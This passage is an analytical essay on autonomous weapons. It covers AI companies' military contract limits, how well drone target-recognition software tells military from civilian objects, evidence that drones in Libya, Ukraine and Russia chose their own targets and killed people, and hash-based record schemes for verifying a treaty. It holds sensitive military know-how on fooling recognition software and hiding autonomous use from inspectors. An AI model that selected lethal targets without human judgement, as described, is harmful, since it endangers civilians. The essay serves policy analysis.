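The principles that OpenAI published in July explain what it means by human judgement. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on a system's use, but the principles do not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". A commander who launches an area-search drone for half an hour could meet that standard, yet the ICRC would call the drone an autonomous weapon. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless describes the principles as consistent with its ban on directing autonomous weapons. That can be true only if OpenAI defines such weapons more narrowly than the ICRC does.

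### Language models and drone cameras

A language model takes in text, and often images, and writes an answer. If an analyst gives it fifty intelligence reports, it can produce a one-page summary that the analyst can check against the originals. The model may misread an instruction or include a detail that appears in none of the reports. Frontier models are so large that they normally run on many chips in a data centre. They can attempt almost any task, so testers can try only a tiny share of the situations they might be used in.

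The vision model on a small attack drone has a much narrower job. It marks the objects in a camera image, labels each one (as a "tank", for example) and scores how well the label fits. It does this many times a second on a cheap module inside the drone, without a communications link. It can't invent an intelligence report. It can mistake a tractor for a tank, and testers can measure how often that happens, though conditions on a battlefield will differ from those on the test range.

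Amodei's argument is about frontier models. It is a good reason not to let Claude read reports, choose a target and send a drone to attack it with nobody checking. It hardly applies to a drone that homes in on radar signals, or to a Ukrainian manufacturer's vision model, whose reliability is a separate question. An army could field thousands of area-search drones without buying anything from Anthropic or OpenAI.

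Some weapons would combine language and vision models. In a voice-controlled swarm, a language model could turn a spoken order into a target type and a search area, and vision models would then look for the targets. If the language model confused the east bank of a river with the west, the vision models would search the wrong bank even if they worked perfectly. After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a Pentagon prize challenge to build such a swarm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

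Anthropic's limits also leave out software that only advises people, which leaves officers to catch the software's mistakes. An officer who relies on a faulty summary can still approve a strike on the wrong building and kill civilians.

### Whether companies should set the limits

Critics object that nobody elected Anthropic. If a few firms make the best models and all impose the same terms, those terms become a national policy that no legislature has voted on. A company with worse motives could use the same power to withhold help in a war it opposed. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

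Anthropic says it was describing the limits of its product. In an email to Michael, Amodei said the proposed restrictions were based on the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft makers likewise tell air forces the speed above which a wing may break, but a pilot in an emergency may exceed that speed and accept the risk. Anthropic's terms prohibited the restricted use unless the company agreed to an exception. If reliability were the only concern, Anthropic could give the Pentagon its test results and a warning, and let it decide.

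Anthropic's case for refusing also depends on the claim that a company may decline to take part in something it expects to kill people by mistake. Few of Anthropic's critics deny this, and Thayer accepts that the company may turn down the Pentagon's business. Selling to the military with conditions attached is harder to justify. Even then, the Pentagon had alternatives, as its eight agreements show, so Anthropic's conditions limited what the military could do with Claude but did not set policy for the armed forces.

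### Why a clause is weaker than a law

A contract clause can also achieve little when the Pentagon has other suppliers. The clause binds only the two parties, who can change it in private. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but the Pentagon could then turn to a company with looser terms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Google's deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

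A law could bind every supplier, including the makers of small vision models, and would not depend on any company's willingness to lose a contract. OpenAI supports legislation on autonomous weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" meant to give operators enough time to think before they approve an attack. Axios judged in April that Congress was far from passing such safeguards. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that does not make them law.

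Until Congress acts, a clause may be better than nothing, especially if the company can enforce it technically. But the September ruling makes that enforcement riskier. The majority treated restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as manipulation of the product, and National Law Review warns that even ordinary software updates could count as manipulation. By that reasoning, the monitoring software that makes OpenAI's limits more credible than Anthropic's could also give the Pentagon grounds to blacklist OpenAI.

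## Whether onboard software can tell a lawful target from a civilian

The accuracy of a small drone's vision model matters most when no person has chosen the target, and AI companies' contracts don't improve it. A pilot using target lock has at least looked at the target before the software takes over. When the drone searches an area for targets itself, only the software distinguishes an army truck from a delivery van. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons doubt that software can do this reliably, while some opponents expect it to do better than frightened soldiers.

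### How a drone recognises a tank

According to CSIS, automatic target recognition software detects something in the camera image, classifies it (as a vehicle or a person, for example) and then tracks it. Current systems mostly use a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers collect thousands of pictures, draw a box around each object and name it. Training then adjusts the numbers until the network's boxes and names mostly match the developers'.

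The network scores each label between 0 and 1. An area-search drone would attack an object if the label was on its list and the score was above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but mistakes more tractors for tanks.

All this has to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, so Ukrainian companies train small networks on small sets of pictures. The network in The Fourth Law's drone learned to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sells a module the size of a bar of soap. CSIS reports that the module's labels include infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But the label "civilian car" describes only the type of vehicle, which might be carrying a family or a mortar crew.

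Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has said Ukraine's software can identify a tank, a vehicle or a human, "but not more than that". DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* reported her view that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". One reason is that much of Ukraine's two million hours of combat footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

### Why accuracy falls in the field

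Distance is the simplest problem. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 100 metres, the picture covers a strip 200 metres wide, and a tank seven metres long fills about 22 pixels. At 500 metres, it fills four or five. A narrower lens would enlarge the tank, but the drone would see less ground at once and take longer to search the same area.

Higher-resolution images help only if the network can use the extra pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that a drone-detection network trained on smaller images found fewer small targets when given higher-resolution ones.

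Smoke, netting and branches hide the outlines and edges that a network relies on. Unfamiliar scenes also cause errors, because a network may have learned to rely on the background of its training pictures, as the software that sorted wolves from huskies did. A network trained on summer footage might therefore do worse in snow. New vehicle types are also a problem, because a network can only fit them into its existing labels or ignore them. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

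### What recent tests found

Publicly available models do badly on small military targets seen from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of models on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars, vans and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, and none of the models had trained on these frames. The score was average precision, which is close to 100% only if a model finds nearly every object, raises few false alarms and draws its boxes in the right places. On objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no model reached 10%. On large objects, the highest score was 59%.

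With the camera in the example above, a tank counts as small beyond about 70 metres.

A model trained on military footage should do better. The scoring was also harsh, since a model lost points if the box it drew around a tank left out the barrel. But the test was lenient on the distinction that matters most to civilians, because it put military and civilian vehicles in a single class. A model that labelled both a tank and a family car "vehicle" was marked correct each time.

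Camouflage also lowers accuracy sharply. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar pictures of seven of those types, but only 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types under camouflage. Using an image generator to add artificial branches and netting to some of the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

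Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the detector usually detected the vehicle but had trouble identifying its type. Mistaking one kind of tank for another may not matter to an army that wants to hit any tank. In an image from a distant drone, though, the same branches would cover a target of only a few pixels.

Tests of fog and heat have mostly used drones as the targets, so their exact figures may not apply to trucks. In the fog test, an ordinary network made no confident detections once the artificial fog became moderate, while one trained on foggy images kept many of them. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that they are less reliable when a target is about as warm as its surroundings. A truck parked on a warm road could be hard to detect for the same reason.

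The effect of the seasons is less clear. Liezenga and colleagues shot all their snowy footage from the ground in Norway and all their aerial footage in France, so their results can't separate the effect of snow from the effect of camera position.

Some researchers report much higher accuracy. *YOLOatr* (2025) gives a figure of up to 99.6% for thermal images of vehicles as far away as 5 kilometres, but does not analyse how that accuracy relates to the rate of false alarms. A system can find nearly every tank and still endanger civilians if it also mistakes many tractors for tanks.

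Most public figures on the products Ukraine uses in combat come from manufacturers and soldiers. The Fourth Law says its module makes missions two to four times more successful, but Channel 24's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* noted that the company had not explained how it tested this. An engineer in a Ukrainian drone brigade told Le Monde that the module locks on to vehicles very well but has difficulty with human figures, according to UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*.

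Success rates like these measure how often a drone hits the object its pilot marked, not how often the software would pick the wrong object by itself. CSIS's report gives figures for ZIR's module on range, target speed and precision, but not on how often it mistakes a minivan for an army truck.

### Why a small error rate can be too high

Even a low rate of false alarms can lead to many wrongful strikes if most of the objects in an area are civilian. In a hypothetical example, drones search an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military and 980 civilian. The software detects 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones, so it selects 19 military objects and about 20 civilian ones. If a drone attacked each of them, more than half of the strikes would hit something civilian.

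The same software gives very different results in other places.

| Area (invented figures) | Military objects | Civilian objects | Military objects selected | Civilian objects selected | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line that residents have left | 900 | 100 | 855 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Mixed area | 20 | 980 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Town | 2 | 998 | 2 | 20 | 91% |

A manufacturer could test the software on the front line, report that 99.8% of its strikes hit military objects, and sell it to an army that uses it in a town. For nine out of ten strikes in the town to hit military objects, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,000 civilian objects, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than 2%.

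The army could instead raise the threshold and accept missing more targets. Suppose this cuts detection from 95% to 60% and false alarms from 2% to 0.2%. In the mixed area, the drones would then select 12 military objects and 2 civilian ones. That is far better, though one strike in seven would still hit a civilian object. In the town, the drones would still select more civilian objects than military ones.

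The 2% rate may be optimistic. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested a method for detecting hostile uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary ones by checking whether a boat moves as its appearance suggests. The method wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic and 12.3% of recreational craft. Such a rate may be tolerable for an alarm that prompts a guard to look again, but not for a weapon that attacks whatever it flags.

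This arithmetic supports the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, since the same flawed software does much less harm where there are few civilian objects to mistake for targets. It also supports the case against a general ban, because the software could be accurate enough on a front line empty of civilians.

### Decoys and disguises

Test results also go out of date because the enemy tries to fool the software. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that by June 2026 Russia was painting military vehicles in bold stripes that might hide them from Ukrainian drones, but experts told Radio Free Europe that no such pattern would work for long. Developers can retrain the network once they have enough pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians can then repaint the trucks.

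In November, Russian troops were reported to be placing uniformed dummies and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says there is no reliable data on whether the decoys work. A drone that attacks a dummy in an empty field wastes its explosive and usually harms nobody.

Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is more dangerous for civilians. If an army moves ammunition in bread vans, its enemy has a reason to retrain the software to flag all bread vans. Reifschneider's method partly avoids this problem by also checking how fast a boat is closing in on the ship or port it might attack. This flagged 94 to 95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked recreational. But a similar check would help less with vans, because a boat racing towards a warship is suspicious,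 while an ammunition van drives much like any other van.

### What a person or object looks like, and what the law protects

Software can recognise an object correctly and still attack it unlawfully. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. If they are right, better recognition would have made the drone more dangerous, because a petrol station's propane tank is normally a civilian object. The Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* says residents have since hung plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from cameras.

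People are harder to judge than objects. A soldier lying still in a field might be dead, badly wounded, asleep or waiting in ambush. Russian soldiers often play dead when they see a drone above them, Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House told The Telegraph, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*. A thermal camera could show that the body is warm, and a sharper one might show blood or a missing limb, but neither would reliably show whether the soldier can still fight.

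Surrender is easier for software to recognise when it takes a standard form. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, for example, if the camera was close enough. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) showed that a standard neural network could find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. It predicts that recognising signs of surrender, and possibly wounded soldiers, would be difficult for software but "not impossible". Soldiers could also carry beacons that signal surrender, but a soldier whose beacon has broken, or who never received one, has the same right to surrender.

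A farmer with a rifle poses a different problem, because even a perfect camera would show only a person with a rifle. Many farmers own guns, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Telling whether this farmer is guarding sheep or acting as a lookout for a mortar crew requires knowing what happened earlier and what people in the area usually do. If doubt remains, the law requires the attacker to treat the person as a civilian. A drone that fires whenever its software scores "person with rifle" above 0.8 does not check whether the person is taking part in hostilities.

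An ambulance is protected even when driving towards enemy lines. It can lose its protection if soldiers use it for attacks, but the other side must normally give them a warning and reasonable time to comply before attacking it. A sensor could detect gunfire from the ambulance, but someone would still have to decide whether a warning was possible, whether patients were inside, and whether the harm to them would be excessive.

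Better cameras could help software see through camouflage and recognize protective emblems, raised hands and some wounds. But the software couldn't determine from the images what the farmer is doing or how much military value would justify harming a patient. Proportionality depends partly on the commander's plan, which the images don't show.

The software might not need to answer these questions. *Warfare* (2026) argues that the law rules out a machine that can't understand context, but the ICRC reads the law less strictly, as placing the legal duties on the commander. A commander could order a drone to attack only tanks, and to break off if it detects anyone else within 50 metres. The software would then apply a cautious rule instead of judging proportionality. But the rule depends on how well the software detects people. People seen from the air are often small objects, on which the models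 tested by Liezenga and colleagues did worst, and people inside a house would not appear in the picture at all.

More general AI models may eventually judge context better, because they can consider a scene and a set of instructions together. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes, but does not test, an assistant that would notice wounded soldiers around an enemy armoured vehicle and tell the operator. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested in simulation whether three small commercial models could tell civilian drones from hostile ones, and each made at least one mistake. One called a civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards". Larger models might avoid that error, but they are too big to run on a cheap drone's computer.

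### Testing software that keeps changing

Testing before use can show how often software errs under the conditions in the test. It takes many trials to show that an error is rare. If the software flags none of 300 civilian vehicles, testers can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the software would still select ten civilian objects in the mixed area described above. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 5,000, testers would need about 15,000 vehicles without a mistake. Test flights could not supply that many. Recorded video could, but repeated frames of the same vehicle would not count as separate trials.

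CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage, and each update makes some of this evidence out of date. Retraining can also correct one weakness while creating another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained the YOLO11 model further on aerial pictures of Chinese cities, its score on military footage rose from 13.3% to 18.8% for footage from the air but fell from 26.7% to 10.6% for footage from the ground. Stein and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tuned a detector for one kind of camouflage.

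A manufacturer that releases a new version every three weeks could keep a library of recorded scenes, including every mistake soldiers have reported, and test each version on it before release. This would catch old errors that had returned, and would cost much less than new flights. The results could also show commanders where not to use the software, for instance in forests or fog. But the enemy may have changed its paint and decoys since the scenes were recorded, and the library would not include those changes.

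A full review of every version might take longer than three weeks, and outdated software could be more dangerous than a lightly tested update. The Pentagon's directive requires new approvals only after a "substantial" change to a weapon's algorithms. A retrained network may run the same code as the old one and still select different targets, so the manufacturer's description of an update is a poor guide to whether it is substantial. Comparing both versions on the same scenes would be a better way to judge.

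### Whether people do any better

Supporters of autonomy reply, correctly, that soldiers also attack the wrong targets. CSIS notes that fatigue and stress affect drone crews and that decoys confuse people as well as algorithms. Ukraine's air force chief said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit mock Patriot launchers and fighter jets, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. Russian officers presumably thought these decoys were real.

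Operators who are rested and have time can also make such errors. In August 2021, American drone crews followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a bomber and killed ten civilians, including seven children. They had recognised the car correctly but misjudged what its driver was doing. A vision model would not have corrected that mistake, because it would also only have identified the car.

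These cases show that people make serious mistakes, but not how often, so they can't show whether software makes fewer. If pilots and software were compared on the same footage, software could well be better at spotting a tank than a pilot at the end of a ten-hour shift. It would be more surprising if software were better at judging whether the farmer was a lawful target.

Even if pilots and onboard software had equal error rates, the software's mistakes would be more likely to repeat across many aircraft. Two pilots who see the same school bus may disagree about it, and one can warn the other. A thousand drones running the same software would tend to make the same mistake about that kind of bus until someone noticed and sent an update, which drones already out of contact would not receive.

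## Whether weapons have already chosen their own targets, and how anyone could tell

The error rates of recognition software matter only if militaries let the software choose targets. For decades, they have let weapons like the Harpy choose which radars to attack, and guns on warships choose which incoming missiles to shoot at. The newer claim is that drones with cameras have selected and attacked people, vehicles or buildings on their own. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats this as settled, citing a Ukrainian test that killed at least two soldiers and a Russian strike that killed three civilians. The evidence is much better for the Russian strike than for the test, and it is weakest for the most famous case, in Libya in 2020.

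### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that forces loyal to the Tripoli government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops with Turkish help. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

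The panel's wording does not establish what newspapers soon suggested, that killer robots had hunted people for the first time. The "or" leaves open whether piloted aircraft or the Kargu-2 did the hunting. A drone that doesn't require a link may still have one, and its operator may have used it. The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took it to mean Haftar's men.

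It is also unclear where the claim came from. Trimble (2021), in the Aviation Week article *UN*, traced it to a footnote citing a single confidential source. But the footnote comes after a later sentence about jamming, so it may not cover the Kargu-2. The panel was investigating breaches of the embargo, so it had to show that Turkey had sent the drone but did not need to find out how anyone flew it.

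Turkish officials denied the story. Ismail Demir, who then ran the country's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Both men had an interest in denying the story, and STM had advertised software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." Jack McDonald of King's College London said in The Verge's article that someone could use the Kargu-2 autonomously, but nobody outside knows whether anyone did. Howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same troops, so even a list of the dead would not show which weapon had killed them.

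The panel also listed an Israeli Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. If soldiers launched it to look for radars, they used an autonomous weapon in Libya regardless of what the Kargu-2 did. The Kargu-2 is more troubling because its makers designed it to attack people, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. Hitoshi Nasu, the lawyer who wrote it, thinks the search for a first victim is misguided and that it matters more whether the drone could have spared fighters who were wounded or trying to surrender.

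### The Ukrainian test of about 2024

In June 2026 New Scientist published an account of a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Its source was the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said soldiers sent ten quadcopters towards the front in a "Terminator" mode, in which the drones searched a set area and attacked whatever they recognised. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could stop them. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. Kokhanovskyy had supplied the technology but said he was not at the test.

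The magazine's headline presents the deaths as fact. The one-line summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) is more careful, attributing the test to "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry". The account establishes little more than that a named man who knew the technology said on the record that soldiers had used it to hunt people. His story contradicts his own government's stated policy, which makes it less likely that he invented it, but he sells drones and wants the policy loosened, so a successful test would help his case. Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

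Nobody watched the attack. Artillery and ordinary drones were killing soldiers on that part of the front every day, so a crew that finds two bodies and a wrecked truck can't be sure what hit them unless it has pictures from shortly before. Nobody saw what the software had classified as a target, either. It may have recognised two soldiers, or it may have attacked the truck and killed two men standing beside it.

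Accounts of the test differ even on its date. Small Wars Journal puts it in the middle of 2024, while Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which ended in 2023. The accounts also differ on how the mode is activated. Tom's Hardware reports that the crew switched it on deliberately, but Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link. If Svitan is right, any jammed flight by a drone with that software could end in an area search, which makes it harder to believe that this happened only once.

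The ten drones destroyed at most three targets, an unimpressive result given that, by CSIS's figures, ten drones without autonomous navigation would have hit one or two. One academic who commented for New Scientist took the episode as a sign that armies fight better with people in the loop, but a single flight of ten drones is too little evidence to show whether that is true.

If the account is accurate, a person still made one decision, which Smith describes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* as allowing the drones to attack anything they identify inside the box. Drones used this way fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and these ones attacked people, which the ICRC says armies do not yet do with such weapons.

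Another Ukrainian case has received less attention but may be better sourced. *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, a Digital Trends article summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former defence minister told the New York Times that those tests had killed no civilians. His statement comes close to confirming that the tests took place, but it leaves open whether they killed soldiers.

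### Russian drones that search for targets

The evidence on Russian weapons comes mostly from wrecks. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a propeller drone with a three-kilogram warhead. The agency said the drone's "key feature" was its ability to "search for and select targets", as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. It had found a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, probably for pictures of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run recognition software. These parts don't prove that the V2U selects targets, because a drone that used map matching only to navigate would need them too.

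The early V2Us also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could control them through the mobile phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Calibre Defence thought software could easily pick out armoured vehicles and howitzers because little else on a battlefield looks like them. Calibre Defence could not determine what the Russians had actually trained the drone to attack.

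The most suggestive incident took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", reported that seven V2U drones formed a circle overhead, then dived at cars outside a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. Coordinates entered before launch could have directed the drones to the market but not to particular cars, so those must have been chosen during the flight. A pilot may have chosen them, since V2Us of that period carried modems. If software did, Long War Journal suggests that it either couldn't tell civilian cars from military ones or had been trained to attack civilian cars because soldiers on both sides drive them.

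By September 2025 Beskrestnov knew of at least three V2Us with no modem, and he concluded that the drone now found and attacked targets alone (Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*). Nobody could have steered those three, but someone could still have chosen a building before launch and left the drone to find it by camera, as a cruise missile does. In February 2026 he showed a V2U with a Chinese modem that passes signals between drones and allows real-time control, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. The Russians have therefore flown the same model with and without a link, so no single conclusion applies to every V2U.

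In July 2026 Beskrestnov found a similar arrangement on the Molniya, one of Russia's cheapest drones. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as writing that the wreck held "only a camera and a computer". By October he was reporting dozens of self-guiding Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia (UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). In an interview covered by Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he explained that an operator gives a self-guiding drone a direction and shows it what a warehouse looks like, and the drone attacks the first one it sees. If the Molniyas work this way, Russia is launching autonomous weapons in large numbers.

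But most of these reports, though they appeared in different outlets, trace back to one man, Beskrestnov. He is a good witness because he is an expert, examines wrecks himself, and has told Ukrainians things they would rather not hear, such as that Russia has overtaken them. However, he works for one side, as an adviser to the Ukrainian president.

There is less evidence about Russia's other drones. The Lancet has had a target-lock mode since at least 2023, but the Institute for the Study of War noted that Western experts doubted in early 2024 how automated it was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, in IBTimes Australia, reports that Ukrainian air defences brought down an MS001 with a Jetson Orin on board. The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. Beskrestnov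 has described another version, the "Geran Seeker", with automatic target recognition. Yet in September 2026 he said it was "a question of time" before Shaheds used neural networks to identify targets. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the Geran Seeker is still a trial or only follows targets that a person has picked.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest case is the attack of 6 July 2026 near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in which the New York Times' sources concluded that a drone had searched for propane tanks. Investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin chip and found no antenna. They could also read the recognition software because its makers had not encrypted it (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Ukrainian officials said the code showed which types of object the drone's makers had trained it to attack. Kateryna Bondar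 of CSIS called the chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting (Staples, 2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*). The code is surely better proof, because hobbyists buy the same chip for a few hundred dollars.

The evidence still has gaps. The drone hit a wall, killing three people sheltering nearby, and never reached the tanks, so the investigators had to infer its target from the code and the location. One of the warring parties also held the wreck.

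Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon also depends on how precisely its operators chose the target. IBTimes Australia reports that Russian operators sent it to the "general vicinity" of the petrol station, while Digital Trends reports that they programmed it to fly to the station. If the operators chose the station, the software only decided which part of it to hit, and the Pentagon might well call the drone semi-autonomous, like a missile aimed at a particular building. If they chose only the neighbourhood, the drone searched a small area and selected a target there, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The deaths would be the same and the attack might be unlawful in either case, but a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would apply in the second and perhaps not in the first. The wreckage would not necessarily show which target the operators had chosen.

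### What a wreck can show

The Libyan case shows why it is generally hard to tell whether a weapon was used autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge. Both modes use the same airframe, camera and explosive, and may differ only in one software setting. Investigators can still learn something from each kind of evidence.

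| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem | No pilot steered the drone | Whether a person fixed the target before launch |
| Antenna or modem present | A pilot could have steered it | Whether one did, or whether jamming had cut the link |
| A computer able to run AI | The drone could recognise objects | Whether it did so, or only used the computer to navigate |
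| Readable code | Which objects the software was looking for | What the operators ordered on that flight |
| Damage on the ground | What the drone hit | What it was aiming at |
| Stored video and flight log | What it saw, and when it settled on a target | Little, if the log survives and is genuine |

The Zaporizhzhia case is strong because the missing antenna and the readable code support the same conclusion. An army with something to hide could encrypt the code, wipe the memory just before impact, or add a modem it never uses. Most drones also destroy much of the evidence when they explode. Small Wars Journal predicts that violations will therefore become harder to verify and easier to deny.

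For the same reason, inspectors could not verify a treaty by counting weapons, as they do with missile silos. If they found target lock on all ten thousand quadcopters in a depot, the owner could install area-search software the following night.

### Keeping a record of every attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Armies would keep tamper-evident records showing that a person had decided to attack, and a treaty organisation could request those records later.

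The idea depends on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a video changes its hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. Suppose a pilot marks a truck at 14:06. The control station saves the picture the pilot saw, the command to attack and the time, and calculates the hash. The army keeps the file secret but promptly sends the hash to the treaty organisation. Months later, someone alleges that a drone struck the truck without a person choosing it. Investigators ask for that one file and calculate its hash again. If the two hashes match, the army has not altered the file since the day of the attack.

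This would answer part of the usual objection about secrecy, since an army would only have to open the files on disputed attacks. The hashes would also need little storage. A common type takes up 32 bytes, so one for each of the perhaps 2.4 million small drones Ukraine uses a year would come to about 77 megabytes, less than a few minutes of good video.

Later proposals add checks on the weapons themselves. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, published in 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers arms inspections and ways to keep checking between them. For example, inspectors could record a hash of the software they approve and compare it a year later with hashes of the software on randomly chosen drones. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models so often that the hashes would seldom match. Inspectors would then have to approve every update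 or accept that a mismatch means little. Türkiye has said that nobody should have to hand over source code.

### What the records would miss

A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that the army made a file for every attack. A unit that launched ten drones in "Terminator" mode could leave no record. Numbering the files in sequence would reveal that one had been deleted, but not that one had never been created. The treaty organisation would have to learn of the attack from someone else, then trace it to one army and one launch among thousands that day. If it managed this, the missing record would count against the army, so the scheme has some use even against armies that cheat. It works best where there are few attacks and many witnesses, and worst on a front like Ukraine's.

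Jamming can prevent even an honest army from knowing whether a drone chose its own target. The control station can record the pilot marking a truck, but if the link then fails, the only record of the drone's last thirty seconds is on the drone and is destroyed when it explodes. The control station's file would look the same whether the drone stayed locked on the truck or dropped it and picked another vehicle.

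A person who pressed "approve" on every suggestion would also leave perfect records. The records would show that someone pressed the button in time, and perhaps how many seconds it took, but not whether that person had thought about the suggestion.

Records would be more useful for checking whether an attack stayed within set limits than for detecting autonomy. Under a treaty like the one the ICRC wants, a commander could lawfully send a drone to search for radars within a set area and time. The record would contain the target type, the area's boundary, the time limit and the commander's name, all fixed before launch so that jamming could not affect them. If the drone then hit a bus five kilometres outside the boundary, investigators could check the strike's location against the record without needing to know what the drone's software had done.

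So far, evidence has become public by chance. The public knows of the 2024 test because a drone maker talked about it two years later, and of the software in Zaporizhzhia because a Russian developer left it unencrypted.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

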